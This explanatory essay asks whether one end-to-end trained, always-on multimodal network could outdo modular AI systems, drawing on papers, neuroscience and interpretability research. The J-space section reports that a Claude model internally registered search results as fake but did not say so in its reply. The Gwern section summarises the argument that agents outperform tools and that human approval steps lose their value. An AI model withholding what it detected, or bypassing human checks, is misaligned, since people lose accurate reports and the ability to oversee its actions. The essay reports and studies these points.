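# Could a single, continuously running neural network with many kinds of input lead to superhuman AI?

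## What is being proposed, and which systems come close?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training tunes the weights until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Almost every prominent AI product of the 2020s contains at least one neural network, and most contain much more. For example, a chatbot that searches the web, runs code and keeps notes on its user combines a network with ordinary software, and often with other networks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes AI models, which predict, classify, decide or generate, from AI systems, which combine one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, to form an application.

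Forecasts of superhuman AI differ over how much of that surrounding machinery will survive. On one view the decisive system will still be an assembly of models, tools and memory stores. On the other, a single network will do the whole job. The single-network view packs together four claims:

1. One set of weights handles all the inputs, reasoning and outputs, and end-to-end training adjusts all of those weights at once from the error in the final output.
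2. The network takes in many kinds of input: text, images, sound, video, perhaps the joint angles of a robot or the readings of a laboratory instrument.
3. It runs continuously. Input arrives and output leaves on a clock, whether or not anyone has typed a prompt.
4. Its reasoning stays in the network's internal activity from one step to the next, and never has to become written text before the network can build on it.

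A unified network is one that satisfies claim 1. A modular system consists of parts that are built or trained separately and pass data to one another through fixed interfaces.

### How a language model works, and where text comes in

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of its input and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language, each layer first mixes information between token positions, which is called attention, and then transforms the vector at each position separately. If h₀ stands for the starting vectors and F for what a layer computes, then h₁ = h₀ + F₁(h₀), h₂ = h₁ + F₂(h₁), and so on up to the top layer L. These intermediate vectors are called the activations, or hidden state. Unlike the weights, they change with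 each input. After the top layer, the model computes softmax(W·h_L), where W is another matrix of weights and softmax converts the resulting numbers into a probability for every token on the list. This whole computation is called a forward pass. The software around the model then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the next pass.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The glossary of *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a language model's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes those changes. In end-to-end training, this calculation runs backwards through every layer, so an error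 in the output can be used to correct weights even in the first layer. End-to-end training stops wherever the calculation cannot pass, such as at a search engine or a second network whose weights the developers have frozen. A model can still learn from success and failure to use a search engine well, but this doesn't change the search engine.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Math for AI safety* describes this text as the main way, for now, to see an AI's reasoning. It also creates the text bottleneck that claim 4 would remove. Attention lets later positions read activations from earlier ones, layer by layer, so the hidden state is not simply lost when the model writes a token. But a result that first appears at the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as the token that the software picked, and long reasoning has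 to repeat this step many times.

The software that does the picking, feeding and routing is called the harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines it as every part of an agent that is fixed code and not model output: the standing instructions placed before each input, the code that handles tool calls, the code that extracts the final answer, and supporting infrastructure. A tool call is model output in an agreed format. The harness recognises it, runs the search or program, and appends the result to the model's text. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes the full loop. A user submits a query, and the harness calls the model, executes any tool call in the output, and calls the model again with the result added, repeating until a stopping condition holds. The same paper calls language models "static, stateless, and passive" and agents "dynamic, stateful,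 and proactive". As it describes them, though, an agent starts with a user's query and ends with an answer, so even an agent that works for hours may not run continuously in the sense of claim 3.

Continuous running also differs from continuous learning. Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they deploy it, and a network could in principle run for years that way, with only its activations changing.

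In this proposal, "superhuman" means AI that does better than the best human specialists at nearly all intellectual work, including work unlike anything in its training data. That is broader than excelling in one field. Machines have long beaten people at chess, and Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* that coding already feels like narrow superintelligence. The definition concerns only results, so a modular system that meets it is as superhuman as a unified network that does.

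### Why a system can have some of these properties and lack others

A text-only language model satisfies claim 1 but fails claim 2. The reverse is also common, where a system takes many kinds of input without being a unified network. Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist Multimodal AI*, survey models that work beyond text and images and describe a typical pipeline. One pretrained network encodes the images, another encodes the sound, a projection layer maps their outputs into the vector space of a language model, and a separate image generator may turn the results into images. The encoders are usually trained separately, and Munikoti and colleagues warn that the encoders' representations may not match.

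Continuous operation on its own is even easier to achieve, since a thermostat does it. A harness with a timer can run a chat model every second, which gives something like claim 3 without changing the network. As for claim 4, a chess network that picks its move in a single forward pass uses no text, but it isn't general.

*The Multimodal Mind*, an undated proposal on a personal website, argues for a single model that perceives, imagines and acts, but its design fails claim 1. Each weight handles only one kind of data. Video tokens pass through video weights and motor commands through action weights, and only the attention operation, which has no weights of its own, connects them. Pretraining adds one block of weights at a time and freezes the earlier ones. This is sensible because data on actions is scarce, and joint training might swamp it or let it disturb skills that the network already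 has. But during this pretraining, no error in a motor command reaches the weights that process images, so the design is closer to a well-connected modular system. A network can have hundreds of specialised parts and still be unified, provided that training adjusts them together.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) describes an early network of that kind, trained on eight datasets at once: recorded speech, labelled photographs, image captions, sentence parsing, and translation between English and German and between English and French, in both directions. Small input networks converted each kind of data into a common representation, and a large shared body did most of the computation. Two layers in the body each contained 240 "experts", small sub-networks from which a learned gate chose four for each input. A command token such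 as "To-English" specified the task.

The results were respectable but well short of the best. On ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, the right label was among the network's top five guesses 86% of the time, against 95% for the leading specialised model. English-to-French translation scored 30.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 40.5 for the best system. Compared with training the same architecture on one task alone, joint training changed little on the large tasks. Accuracy went from 67% to 66% on ImageNet and from 71% to 72% per token on English-to-German translation. On speech, where data was scarcer, per-token accuracy rose from 23% to 41%. Parsing improved even when the only companion task was ImageNet, with fully correct parse trees rising from 11.7% to 12.7%, and to 14.5% with all eight tasks. Kaiser and colleagues suspected that the tasks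 share basic computations. They may be right, but some of the gain could simply come from size, because the eight-task network had four times as many experts as the single-task versions.

The network met claims 1 and 2, but it produced only text and category labels, ran only when someone gave it an input, and did nothing resembling extended reasoning.

The next year, Schmidhuber (2018) proposed a design that was, on paper, much closer to the full proposal. *One Big Net For Everything* describes a recurrent network named ONE, whose activations at one time step feed into the next. At every step, ONE receives three vectors, which contain sensor readings, the encoded current goal and rewards. It then outputs an action and a prediction of its next sensor readings. Text has no special role, and spoken commands can come in through a microphone like any other signal.

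Most of the report is about how such a network could keep acquiring skills without losing old ones. A copy of ONE learns each new task by trial and error, for example through simulated evolution of its weights, while a fresh network tries the same task from scratch in case past learning has become a handicap. In the next phase, which Schmidhuber compares to dreaming, the original ONE trains by gradient descent on stored recordings of the new skill and of all the old skills still worth keeping. It also trains on every recording, including failures, to predict its next inputs, for example by minimising the squared error ‖pred(t) − sense(t+1)‖². The report combines the two methods because evolution would take far too long to learn speech recognition, but can easily teach one copy always to go to the north-east corner of a maze and another always to go to the north-west corner. Gradient descent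 can then teach ONE to link each behaviour to the right spoken command without further trials in the maze.

ONE would take in many inputs, run on a clock (though Schmidhuber divides its operation into separate trials) and keep its reasoning in its activations. It satisfies claim 1 only loosely, because copies of the network learn new skills and the main network then learns to imitate them. A larger problem is that Schmidhuber's report contains algorithms but no experiments. He noted that learning control by evolution was feasible only for networks much smaller than the commercial ones of the time.

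Google pursued a similar idea with far more money. Jeff Dean's *Introducing Pathways* (2021) listed three faults of the models of the time: each did one thing, handled one kind of data, and activated its whole network for every task. Pathways was to be a single model for "thousands or millions of things". The written word "leopard", the sound of the word and a video of a leopard running would all activate the same internal concept. Only small parts of the network would activate for any one task.

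Google first built something more limited, and the name "Pathways" now covers several things. Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues' *Pathways* (2022) describes software for scheduling computation across thousands of chips, not a model. In tests, the software kept 2,048 chips close to fully busy. The first large model trained with it was PaLM. Narang and Chowdhery's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022) reports that PaLM had 540 billion parameters, was trained on 6,144 chips, and learned from text and code. It was dense, so the whole network ran for every token. Of the three faults, PaLM addressed only the narrowness of tasks, and only within language.

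In a 2026 conversation at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash, published in edited form by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean says that all three ideas are present in Google's current Gemini models. His colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu adds that Gemini Omni jointly trains abilities that used to be separate, namely Gemini's understanding of text and images and the video generation of a model named Veo. Both are developers describing their own product, and they give no measurements. Even if their statements are accurate, they bear only on claims 1 and 2. The 2021 plan did not mention running without prompts or reasoning outside text.

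### How present systems compare

The comparison also includes three more kinds of system. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. A streaming model takes in and produces speech or video at the same time, without fixed turns. A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. The table describes typical designs, and individual systems vary.

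| System | One set of weights, trained end to end | Many kinds of input | Runs without prompts | No text bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model with tools | Partial: the model, not the harness | Present in most | Absent: starts from a query | Absent: reasons in text |
| Looped transformer | Present | Absent: usually text only | Absent | Partial: loops, then writes a token |
| Streaming speech and video model | Partial: often separate encoders | Present | Present during a session | Partial: many also emit text |
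| Robot policy | Partial: often pretrained parts | Present | Partial: on a clock, within a task | Partial: some write plans |
| Human brain | Partial: one organ, no known single error signal | Present | Present | Present: thought need not be verbal |

The brain's entry under training is the debatable one. Its parts develop together and adapt to one another, which resembles a unified network. *Introducing Pathways*, however, stresses that the brain has many parts specialised for different tasks and uses only a few at a time. Neuroscientists have not settled whether anything in the brain corresponds to a gradient that runs from a final error back through every connection. So the brain is good evidence that general intelligence can go together with many kinds of input, constant activity and wordless thought. It is weaker evidence for end-to-end training, and it is evidence of human performance,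 not superhuman performance.

### Possible, first or necessary

Arguments about the proposal often slide between three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether a network with all four properties could be superhuman at all. Schmidhuber's report gives the usual theoretical reason for thinking it could: a recurrent network is a general-purpose computer whose weights are its program, so in principle it can run any problem-solving procedure. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that any affordable training run would find them.

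Whether such a network would reach superhuman AI before a modular system depends on cost, engineering and investment. A unified network might be possible and still arrive second, because tools and harnesses improve sooner or because companies already know how to sell them. Kilpatrick, however, expects the current rush to build agent harnesses to last only about twelve months, after which models will absorb the scaffolding and run it natively. Google meanwhile uses a single harness of its own, Antigravity, across search, the Gemini app and its cloud business. This is compatible with Kilpatrick's prediction, but it suggests that harnesses are still useful.

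The strongest claim is that superhuman AI requires a network of this kind. It is also the easiest to refute, because one superhuman modular system would disprove it. Munikoti and colleagues report a conjecture that multimodal models "may be a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence", but this concerns only claim 2. The typical pipeline in their survey, which places separately trained encoders around a language model, would satisfy it.

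## Why expect one trained network to do better than a system built from parts?

Engineers build most complicated things from parts, and for good reasons. Anyone who expects superhuman AI to come from a single network has to explain why intelligence should be an exception.

### The bitter lesson

The most frequently cited explanation is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, which leaves adding their own knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. Some years later they have far more computation, and the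 hand-built knowledge makes it harder for the program to use it.

In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves did the same in Go 20 years later. Statistical speech recognisers beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

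Very little of this history involves single networks, though. The 1997 chess program relied on search and special hardware, and by Sutton's account learning played no big role. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combined neural networks with a tree search that its developers wrote as ordinary code. Statistical speech recognisers usually had separate models for sounds, pronunciations and word sequences. Sutton favours two methods, search and learning, and a harness can also run a search.

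The lesson does apply where the boundary between two parts reflects someone's theory of how the task works. For example, a voice assistant that transcribes speech, reasons about the transcript and reads out a reply is built on the assumption that a conversation consists only of words. Sutton warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". But he also says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect a hand-assembled system to become superhuman first, if superhuman AI is close. His evidence is also a set of cases he picked as an advocate, from fields where it is fairly easy to check whether a program won the game or recognised the word.

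### What joint training adds

A more direct argument for a single network is that its parts can be trained together on the final task. Suppose one part, f, turns a recording x into an intermediate result z = f(x), and another part, g, turns z into the final output. In separate training, developers adjust f until z matches transcripts written by people, freeze f, and then adjust g to reduce the final loss L. In joint training, they adjust the weights of both parts together to minimise L(g(f(x)), y), where y is the desired output.

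Any pair of weights that separate training could find is also available to joint training. So the lowest possible loss under joint training can't be higher than under separate training, and it may be lower.

In practice, joint training helps because it adjusts the weights θ of f according to their effect on the final loss L, using the gradient ∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z)·(∂z/∂θ). The factor ∂L/∂z measures how much each detail of the intermediate result z affects that loss, and separate training leaves it out. For example, a transcriber trained only to minimise the number of wrong words treats "a" for "the" and "fifty" for "fifteen" as equally bad. In an assistant that sets timers, confusing the numbers is much worse, and joint training would more strongly correct the weights that cause it.

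Training the parts of a system together by gradient descent requires the intermediate results passed between them to be able to vary smoothly. A transcript is a string of discrete words, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. Developers who want joint training usually replace the words with vectors. They can also use trial and error, which gives a much noisier training signal.

The argument is also about the best weights that exist, which training may not find. Training the parts separately has an advantage here, because a transcriber gets a correct answer for every word, while a jointly trained assistant may get one rating for a whole conversation. Transcribed speech is also much easier to collect than recordings of good spoken replies.

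### What gets lost at an interface

Earlier parts can lose information that no training of the later parts can recover. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. By the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be split in two ways:

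I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The vertical bar means "given that we already know". Once we know Y, Z adds no information about X, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. The term I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

Suppose a user of the voice assistant says "Great, another meeting" sincerely half the time and sarcastically half the time, and a good listener could always tell which from the recording. The recording then carries one bit of information about the tone (X). If the transcriber writes the same three words either way, the transcript (Y) carries zero bits about the tone, and so does the assistant's reply (Z). An assistant that tries to respond to the tone will therefore be right half the time, however capable its reasoning model is.

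A slightly better transcriber might add an exclamation mark to 80% of the sincere remarks and 40% of the sarcastic ones. The transcript then carries about 0.12 bits of information about the tone. The best any reasoning model can do from that transcript is to assume sincerity when there is an exclamation mark and sarcasm when there isn't, which is right 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6). The assistant may guess better if it also reads the user's calendar, but the extra information then comes from the calendar and not from the user's voice.

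The same thing happens with output. If the reasoning model passes "I'm sorry to hear that" to a speech generator as plain text, the generator has to infer how to say it from the words alone.

This is probably the clearest argument for a unified network, but it's easy to overstate. The inequality also applies inside a unified network, where each stage can only keep or lose information about the recording. A useful network has to discard most of its input. With end-to-end training, the final error shapes what the system keeps and discards, whereas an engineer would otherwise have fixed that choice in advance.

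Engineers can also pass more information through an interface. They could add a label for tone, send vectors instead of words, or let the reasoning model go back to the recording. Going back to the recording breaks the chain that the inequality assumes. Labels only help with losses that somebody has foreseen, though, and a recording can also reveal the speaker's hesitation, age and accent, or a child crying in the background. Some interfaces lose nothing that matters. For example, a calculator needs only the numbers and the operation to work out 4,817 × 362.

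### The case for parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made the classic case for building systems from parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 pieces each. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a bigger unit, and joins ten bigger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption is 1% at each piece, Tempus has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of finishing a watch on each attempt, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora must complete 111 units per watch, but his chance of finishing a unit on each attempt is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Simon calculated that Tempus would take roughly 4,000 times as long per watch.

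Unlike Tempus, developers training a neural network lose at most hours of work to an interruption, because gradient descent improves all the weights a little at a time and they save copies. Simon's idea of near-decomposability is more useful here. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within each part and weak, though not zero, between parts. Simon's example was heat in a building. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so over a few minutes each room behaves almost independently, and over a day only the average temperature of each room matters to the others.

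Near-decomposability gives a rule for when dividing a system into parts does little harm. Separating a reasoning model from a calendar database does little, because they only need to exchange a short query and a short answer. Separating the processing of a sentence's sound from the processing of its meaning does more, because tone and words constantly affect each other. The argument from interface loss is therefore compatible with Simon's, and the open question is how much of intelligence depends on parts that interact this closely.

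When dividing a system into parts loses little useful information, the practical advantages are large. Engineers can test a calendar tool against known answers, fix it without retraining anything, and reuse it in another product. If a system has ten parts with ten relevant settings each, testing the parts separately takes 100 tests, while testing every combination would take ten billion. But separate tests are enough only if the parts don't interact in unexpected ways. For example, a transcriber can pass every test of word accuracy and still leave out the speaker's tone, which another part may need.

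In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) argues that developers of a modular perception system can train and debug each module independently, and add a new one without retraining the rest. Luthra also claims that a failure in one module doesn't destabilise the whole system, which seems too strong, since a misheard word can cause errors in everything that depends on it. The modules communicate through a shared vector space, with feedback in both directions, rather than through text. That seems sensible, but with this choice Luthra also concedes quite a lot to the argument that information is lost at the interfaces between modules. The supporting experiment concerns the stability of a language model's internal features, so it's weak evidence about overall capability.

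### Services or agents?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a collection of AI systems could be superhuman at nearly all tasks without any one component being a general agent. Earlier studies had usually pictured a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler looked instead at how people produce AI systems and what the systems do. Research and development produces systems that perform tasks, or "services", such as translation, engineering design or theorem proving. Building new AI services is also a task, so it can become a service too, which could let the whole collection keep improving. Pablo's (2022) summary for the Effective Altruism Forum describes agency as an optional capability on this approach.

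If Drexler is right, superhuman AI doesn't require a unified network. But his report is a conceptual model, so it can't by itself show that a system built from parts would work as well as an integrated one, or arrive sooner.

The best-known reply to views of this kind, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is older than the report. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and shows it to a driver who decides what to do. Gwern argues that systems that act for themselves will be more intelligent and more commercially successful than such tools.

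The commercial argument is based on Amdahl's law. If a human step takes a fraction s of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/s times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can at best double its speed. Human checks may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the people at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because their program could exploit a mistake by the human on the other team.

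The argument about intelligence is that choosing well is part of learning and thinking well. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. In statistics, for example, an experiment that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the data that a fixed design would use. Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents can match or exceed tools, provided they have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. An agent can always decline to act, so tools are a special case of agents.

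These arguments count only partly against Drexler. Amdahl's law is a serious problem for a system in which a person approves each step, but a much smaller one for software services that call one another in milliseconds. Gwern's agent is itself a modular system, since it gains partly by making good use of external software, databases and long-term memory. The dispute is about whether AI will act on its own, which doesn't depend on whether it is a single network. A unified network could be a passive tool, like an image classifier, and an agent could consist of dozens of separate programs.

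Developments since then give some support to both Gwern and Drexler. Companies have moved quickly from chatbots towards agents that carry out long tasks, as Gwern predicted. But the agents they sell are mostly models in a harness with tools, so an agent is one product among others, much as Drexler described. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later remark by Drexler that he takes it for granted that concerns about agents are important, so the two positions may be closer than the titles suggest. Drexler's picture fits less well with how many of these systems now rely on one general language model for work that might have gone to hundreds of specialised services.

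### Can training discover the right parts?

In both Gwern's proof and the argument for joint training, the broader class of systems contains the narrower one, so the best system in the broader class must be at least as good as the best in the narrower one. Experiments in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) show how misleading such reasoning can be.

Mittal and colleagues created artificial tasks in which the correct division of labour was known. In the simplest, each example contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for the rule that applies. The correct answer is y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂, where each rule has its own α and β. A harder version requires a network to search a sequence and retrieve items from it, and another requires it to update a running state. In both, the rule can change from one position to the next. They then compared four designs, one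 monolithic and three modular. Each modular design has as many modules as there are rules, and its output is a weighted sum of the modules' outputs.

| Design | What chooses the module | What training must discover |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing: one network receives the data and the label | Everything |
| Modular | Each module's own confidence, computed from data and label | Which module does what, and that only the label matters for the choice |
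| Modular-op | A function that sees only the label | Which module does what |
| GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The label itself, one module per rule | Only how to carry out each rule |

With enough capacity, the monolithic network can represent everything the other three designs in the table can, and each of those three can represent less than the one above it. If performance depended only on the best weights available to each design, the monolithic network would always do at least as well as the others.

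The monolithic network usually lost. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules and five network sizes. The design with specialisation given in advance won most of the comparisons, learned faster, and did better on inputs unlike its training data. Its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular design, which had to learn how to divide the work among its modules, beat the monolithic network only by a small margin on average. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well, and sometimes better.

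The ordinary modular design did poorly largely because of what the paper calls collapse. In one example, one module never activated while another covered two rules. Collapse got worse with more rules, and choosing the module from the rule label alone reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A good division of labour existed and would have improved the results, but gradient descent on the task error often failed to find it.

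All four designs were trained end to end, so each is a unified network by the definition used here. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that separately trained parts connected by a harness would do better. It shows that the right structure can help a great deal, that having modules available is a poor substitute for having the right ones, and that training doesn't reliably discover them. The tasks also favoured modularity because the data consisted of separate rules, and the researchers used generic training settings without tuning them. In most real problems, nobody can supply the correct list of rules. Sutton would presumably add that we should expect built-in knowledge to give an advantage before computation grows, and experiments on small networks can't rule that out.

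### What the brain is evidence for

People who favour a single network often point to the human brain, the only known example of general human-level intelligence. But the brain also has specialised regions. Luthra lists several in the visual system, including the fusiform face area for faces, V5 for motion and V4 for colour.

Language also seems to have its own brain regions. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reviewed the evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language, can still do arithmetic, play chess, reason about causes and work out what other people believe. Conversely, some people with severe reasoning difficulties speak fluently. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little to sums, logic puzzles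 or computer code, which other areas handle.

This is good evidence that reasoning doesn't have to pass through words as it happens. It's weaker evidence that people can become good reasoners without language, because nearly all of the patients had used language for decades before their injury. It also gives some support to both sides of the dispute over parts. The brain doesn't have to put its reasoning into words, which favors a single network, but one reason is that it has separate machinery for language, which favors a system built from parts.

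Research on inner speech also suggests that it helps with some kinds of thinking, but that not all thinking takes place in it. Heavey and Hurlburt, in *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008), gave 30 students a device that beeped at random moments and asked them what was in their minds just before. On average, inner speech was present in about a quarter of the samples, though this varied greatly between people. Thoughts with no words or images were nearly as common. Nedergaard and Lupyan, in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), found that adults who report little inner speech were worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhyme, but no worse at switching between tasks. Both studies rely on people's descriptions of their own minds, so they may miss inner speech that people don't notice.

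Experiments on ferrets suggest that the specialisation of brain regions depends a great deal on their input. If it came entirely from a fixed genetic plan, the brain would be a poor model for a network that learns its own structure. From the 1980s, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex, now receiving signals from the eye, formed a map of the visual field, and its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. When later shown lights that only the rewired pathway could process, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

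So cortex that normally handles sound can learn to support a kind of sight. But the rewired cortex had less orderly maps than normal visual cortex, and the animals saw less sharply. The ferrets were also newborns with most of the usual wiring in place. The results fit a general learning process that works within an inherited layout. In the terms of the 2022 experiment, evolution provides part of the brain's specialisation in advance, and the brain learns the rest.

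Information doesn't flow freely through the whole brain either. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processors work in parallel, outside awareness, and share results through a hub with very limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, give the usual estimate of human working memory as three or four items in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They also mention visual illusions that change what people report seeing but not necessarily how they move their hands. Accurate information seems to reach one system but not another, which looks like a form of interface loss inside the brain.

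The analogy with the brain shows that several of the proposed properties are compatible with general intelligence. It doesn't show that they are necessary, because the brain is a single example and we can't separate its properties to see which ones intelligence requires. Much of what people achieve, such as designing aircraft, also depends on writing, instruments, computers and other people, so the best human work is also evidence for systems built from parts.

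### A unified network can develop parts of its own

End-to-end training can also produce specialised structure inside a network designed without any, so the choice between one network and many parts is less stark than it sounds. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a global workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models.

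Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, at each point in its processing. For every layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state there alters the final hidden state at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The averaging separates a general tendency to mention "spider" from the effect the same activity has in one particular sentence. Typically, only about 25 of these word-linked directions are strongly active at any point. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the set of states that such small combinations can form.

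The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it had a large influence on reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for ant, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions like this, such swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to match the new concept 70% of the time.

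They also tested whether different processes use the same representation. For example, they replaced "France" with another country in the J-space, then asked about the country's capital, language, continent and so on. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the answer became correct for the substitute in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. These results fall well short of a universal broadcast, but it is hard to explain how one edit could change the answers to several unrelated kinds of question unless some of the machinery is shared.

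Routine processing mostly bypassed this hub. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, they removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, over a band of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which suggests that written reasoning can partly replace this internal store.

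The J-space also had limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were detectable in the J-space at once, and no more than one or two within a single layer. Some of the model's attention components also seem to specialise in passing J-space content between positions. When the top 1% of them were switched off, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random components had no such effect.

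Nobody designed this division of labour. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a general solution to flexible processing that both brains and artificial networks arrive at. They exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team during the study, so their view is expert comment, not an independent test. They also stress that Claude, unlike the brain, has no body, no lasting memory of events, and little activity that sustains itself without input.

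The finding is compatible with the collapse that Mittal and colleagues saw. They measured whether each module took on exactly one rule, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found a looser distinction, between a shared hub and everything else, in a far larger network. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the rest of the processing consists of self-contained modules. The lens is also biased, since it can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens. And a model trained largely on text may be organised around words more than a network trained mainly on video or movement would be.

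Training can adapt what goes into an internal hub to what the rest of the network uses, which is a clear advantage over an interface between separate programs. But the hub has only some of the practical benefits of separate parts. Researchers can inspect it. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results in a test, the words "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the J-space, but the model's reply didn't mention them. Researchers can't detach the hub, test it alone or replace it with a better one, because the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else.

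## Does learning from many kinds of input make a single network more capable?

A language model trained only on text can still be a single network, so the case for adding images, sound and video needs separate evidence. Some of the benefit is obvious, because a model that has never learned from images can't read an X-ray. A more ambitious hope is that training a network on video of objects falling, rolling and blocking one another will also improve its reasoning about problems posed in text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) call text a "lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know objects only by their shadows. They also argue that developers are running out of high-quality text, while the visual world supplies almost endless data.

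### How images and sound become part of the sequence

A transformer can process a vector whether it came from a word or a photograph. A common way to turn an image into vectors is to cut it into small square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. Multiplying that list by a matrix of learned weights gives a vector of the same length as a word's vector. The image adds 256 of these vectors to the sequence, between the words before and after it.

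Developers handle sound in much the same way, typically by cutting a recording into slices of a fraction of a second and turning each slice into a vector. Video is a series of images, so even at one frame per second, a minute of it adds more than 15,000 vectors.

Producing images takes extra machinery, because picking the next token from a fixed list suits words better than continuous shades of colour. Tong and colleagues train one network with two losses. On text, the network predicts the next token. On images, they mix the image's vectors z₀ with random noise ε:

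z_t = (1 − t)·ε + t·z₀

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image), and the network learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. To generate a new image, it starts from noise and follows its own predictions in 25 steps. The total loss is the text loss plus three times the image loss, so both kinds of error adjust the attention weights that text and images share.

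### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, image patches and text tokens enter the same network almost unprocessed, and attention can combine them from the first layer. In late fusion, a separate network, the encoder, first processes the image alone, and the main model receives only the encoder's output. Late fusion is more common because developers can attach an existing encoder to an existing language model. However, if the encoder drops the small print on a photographed label, the language model never receives it.

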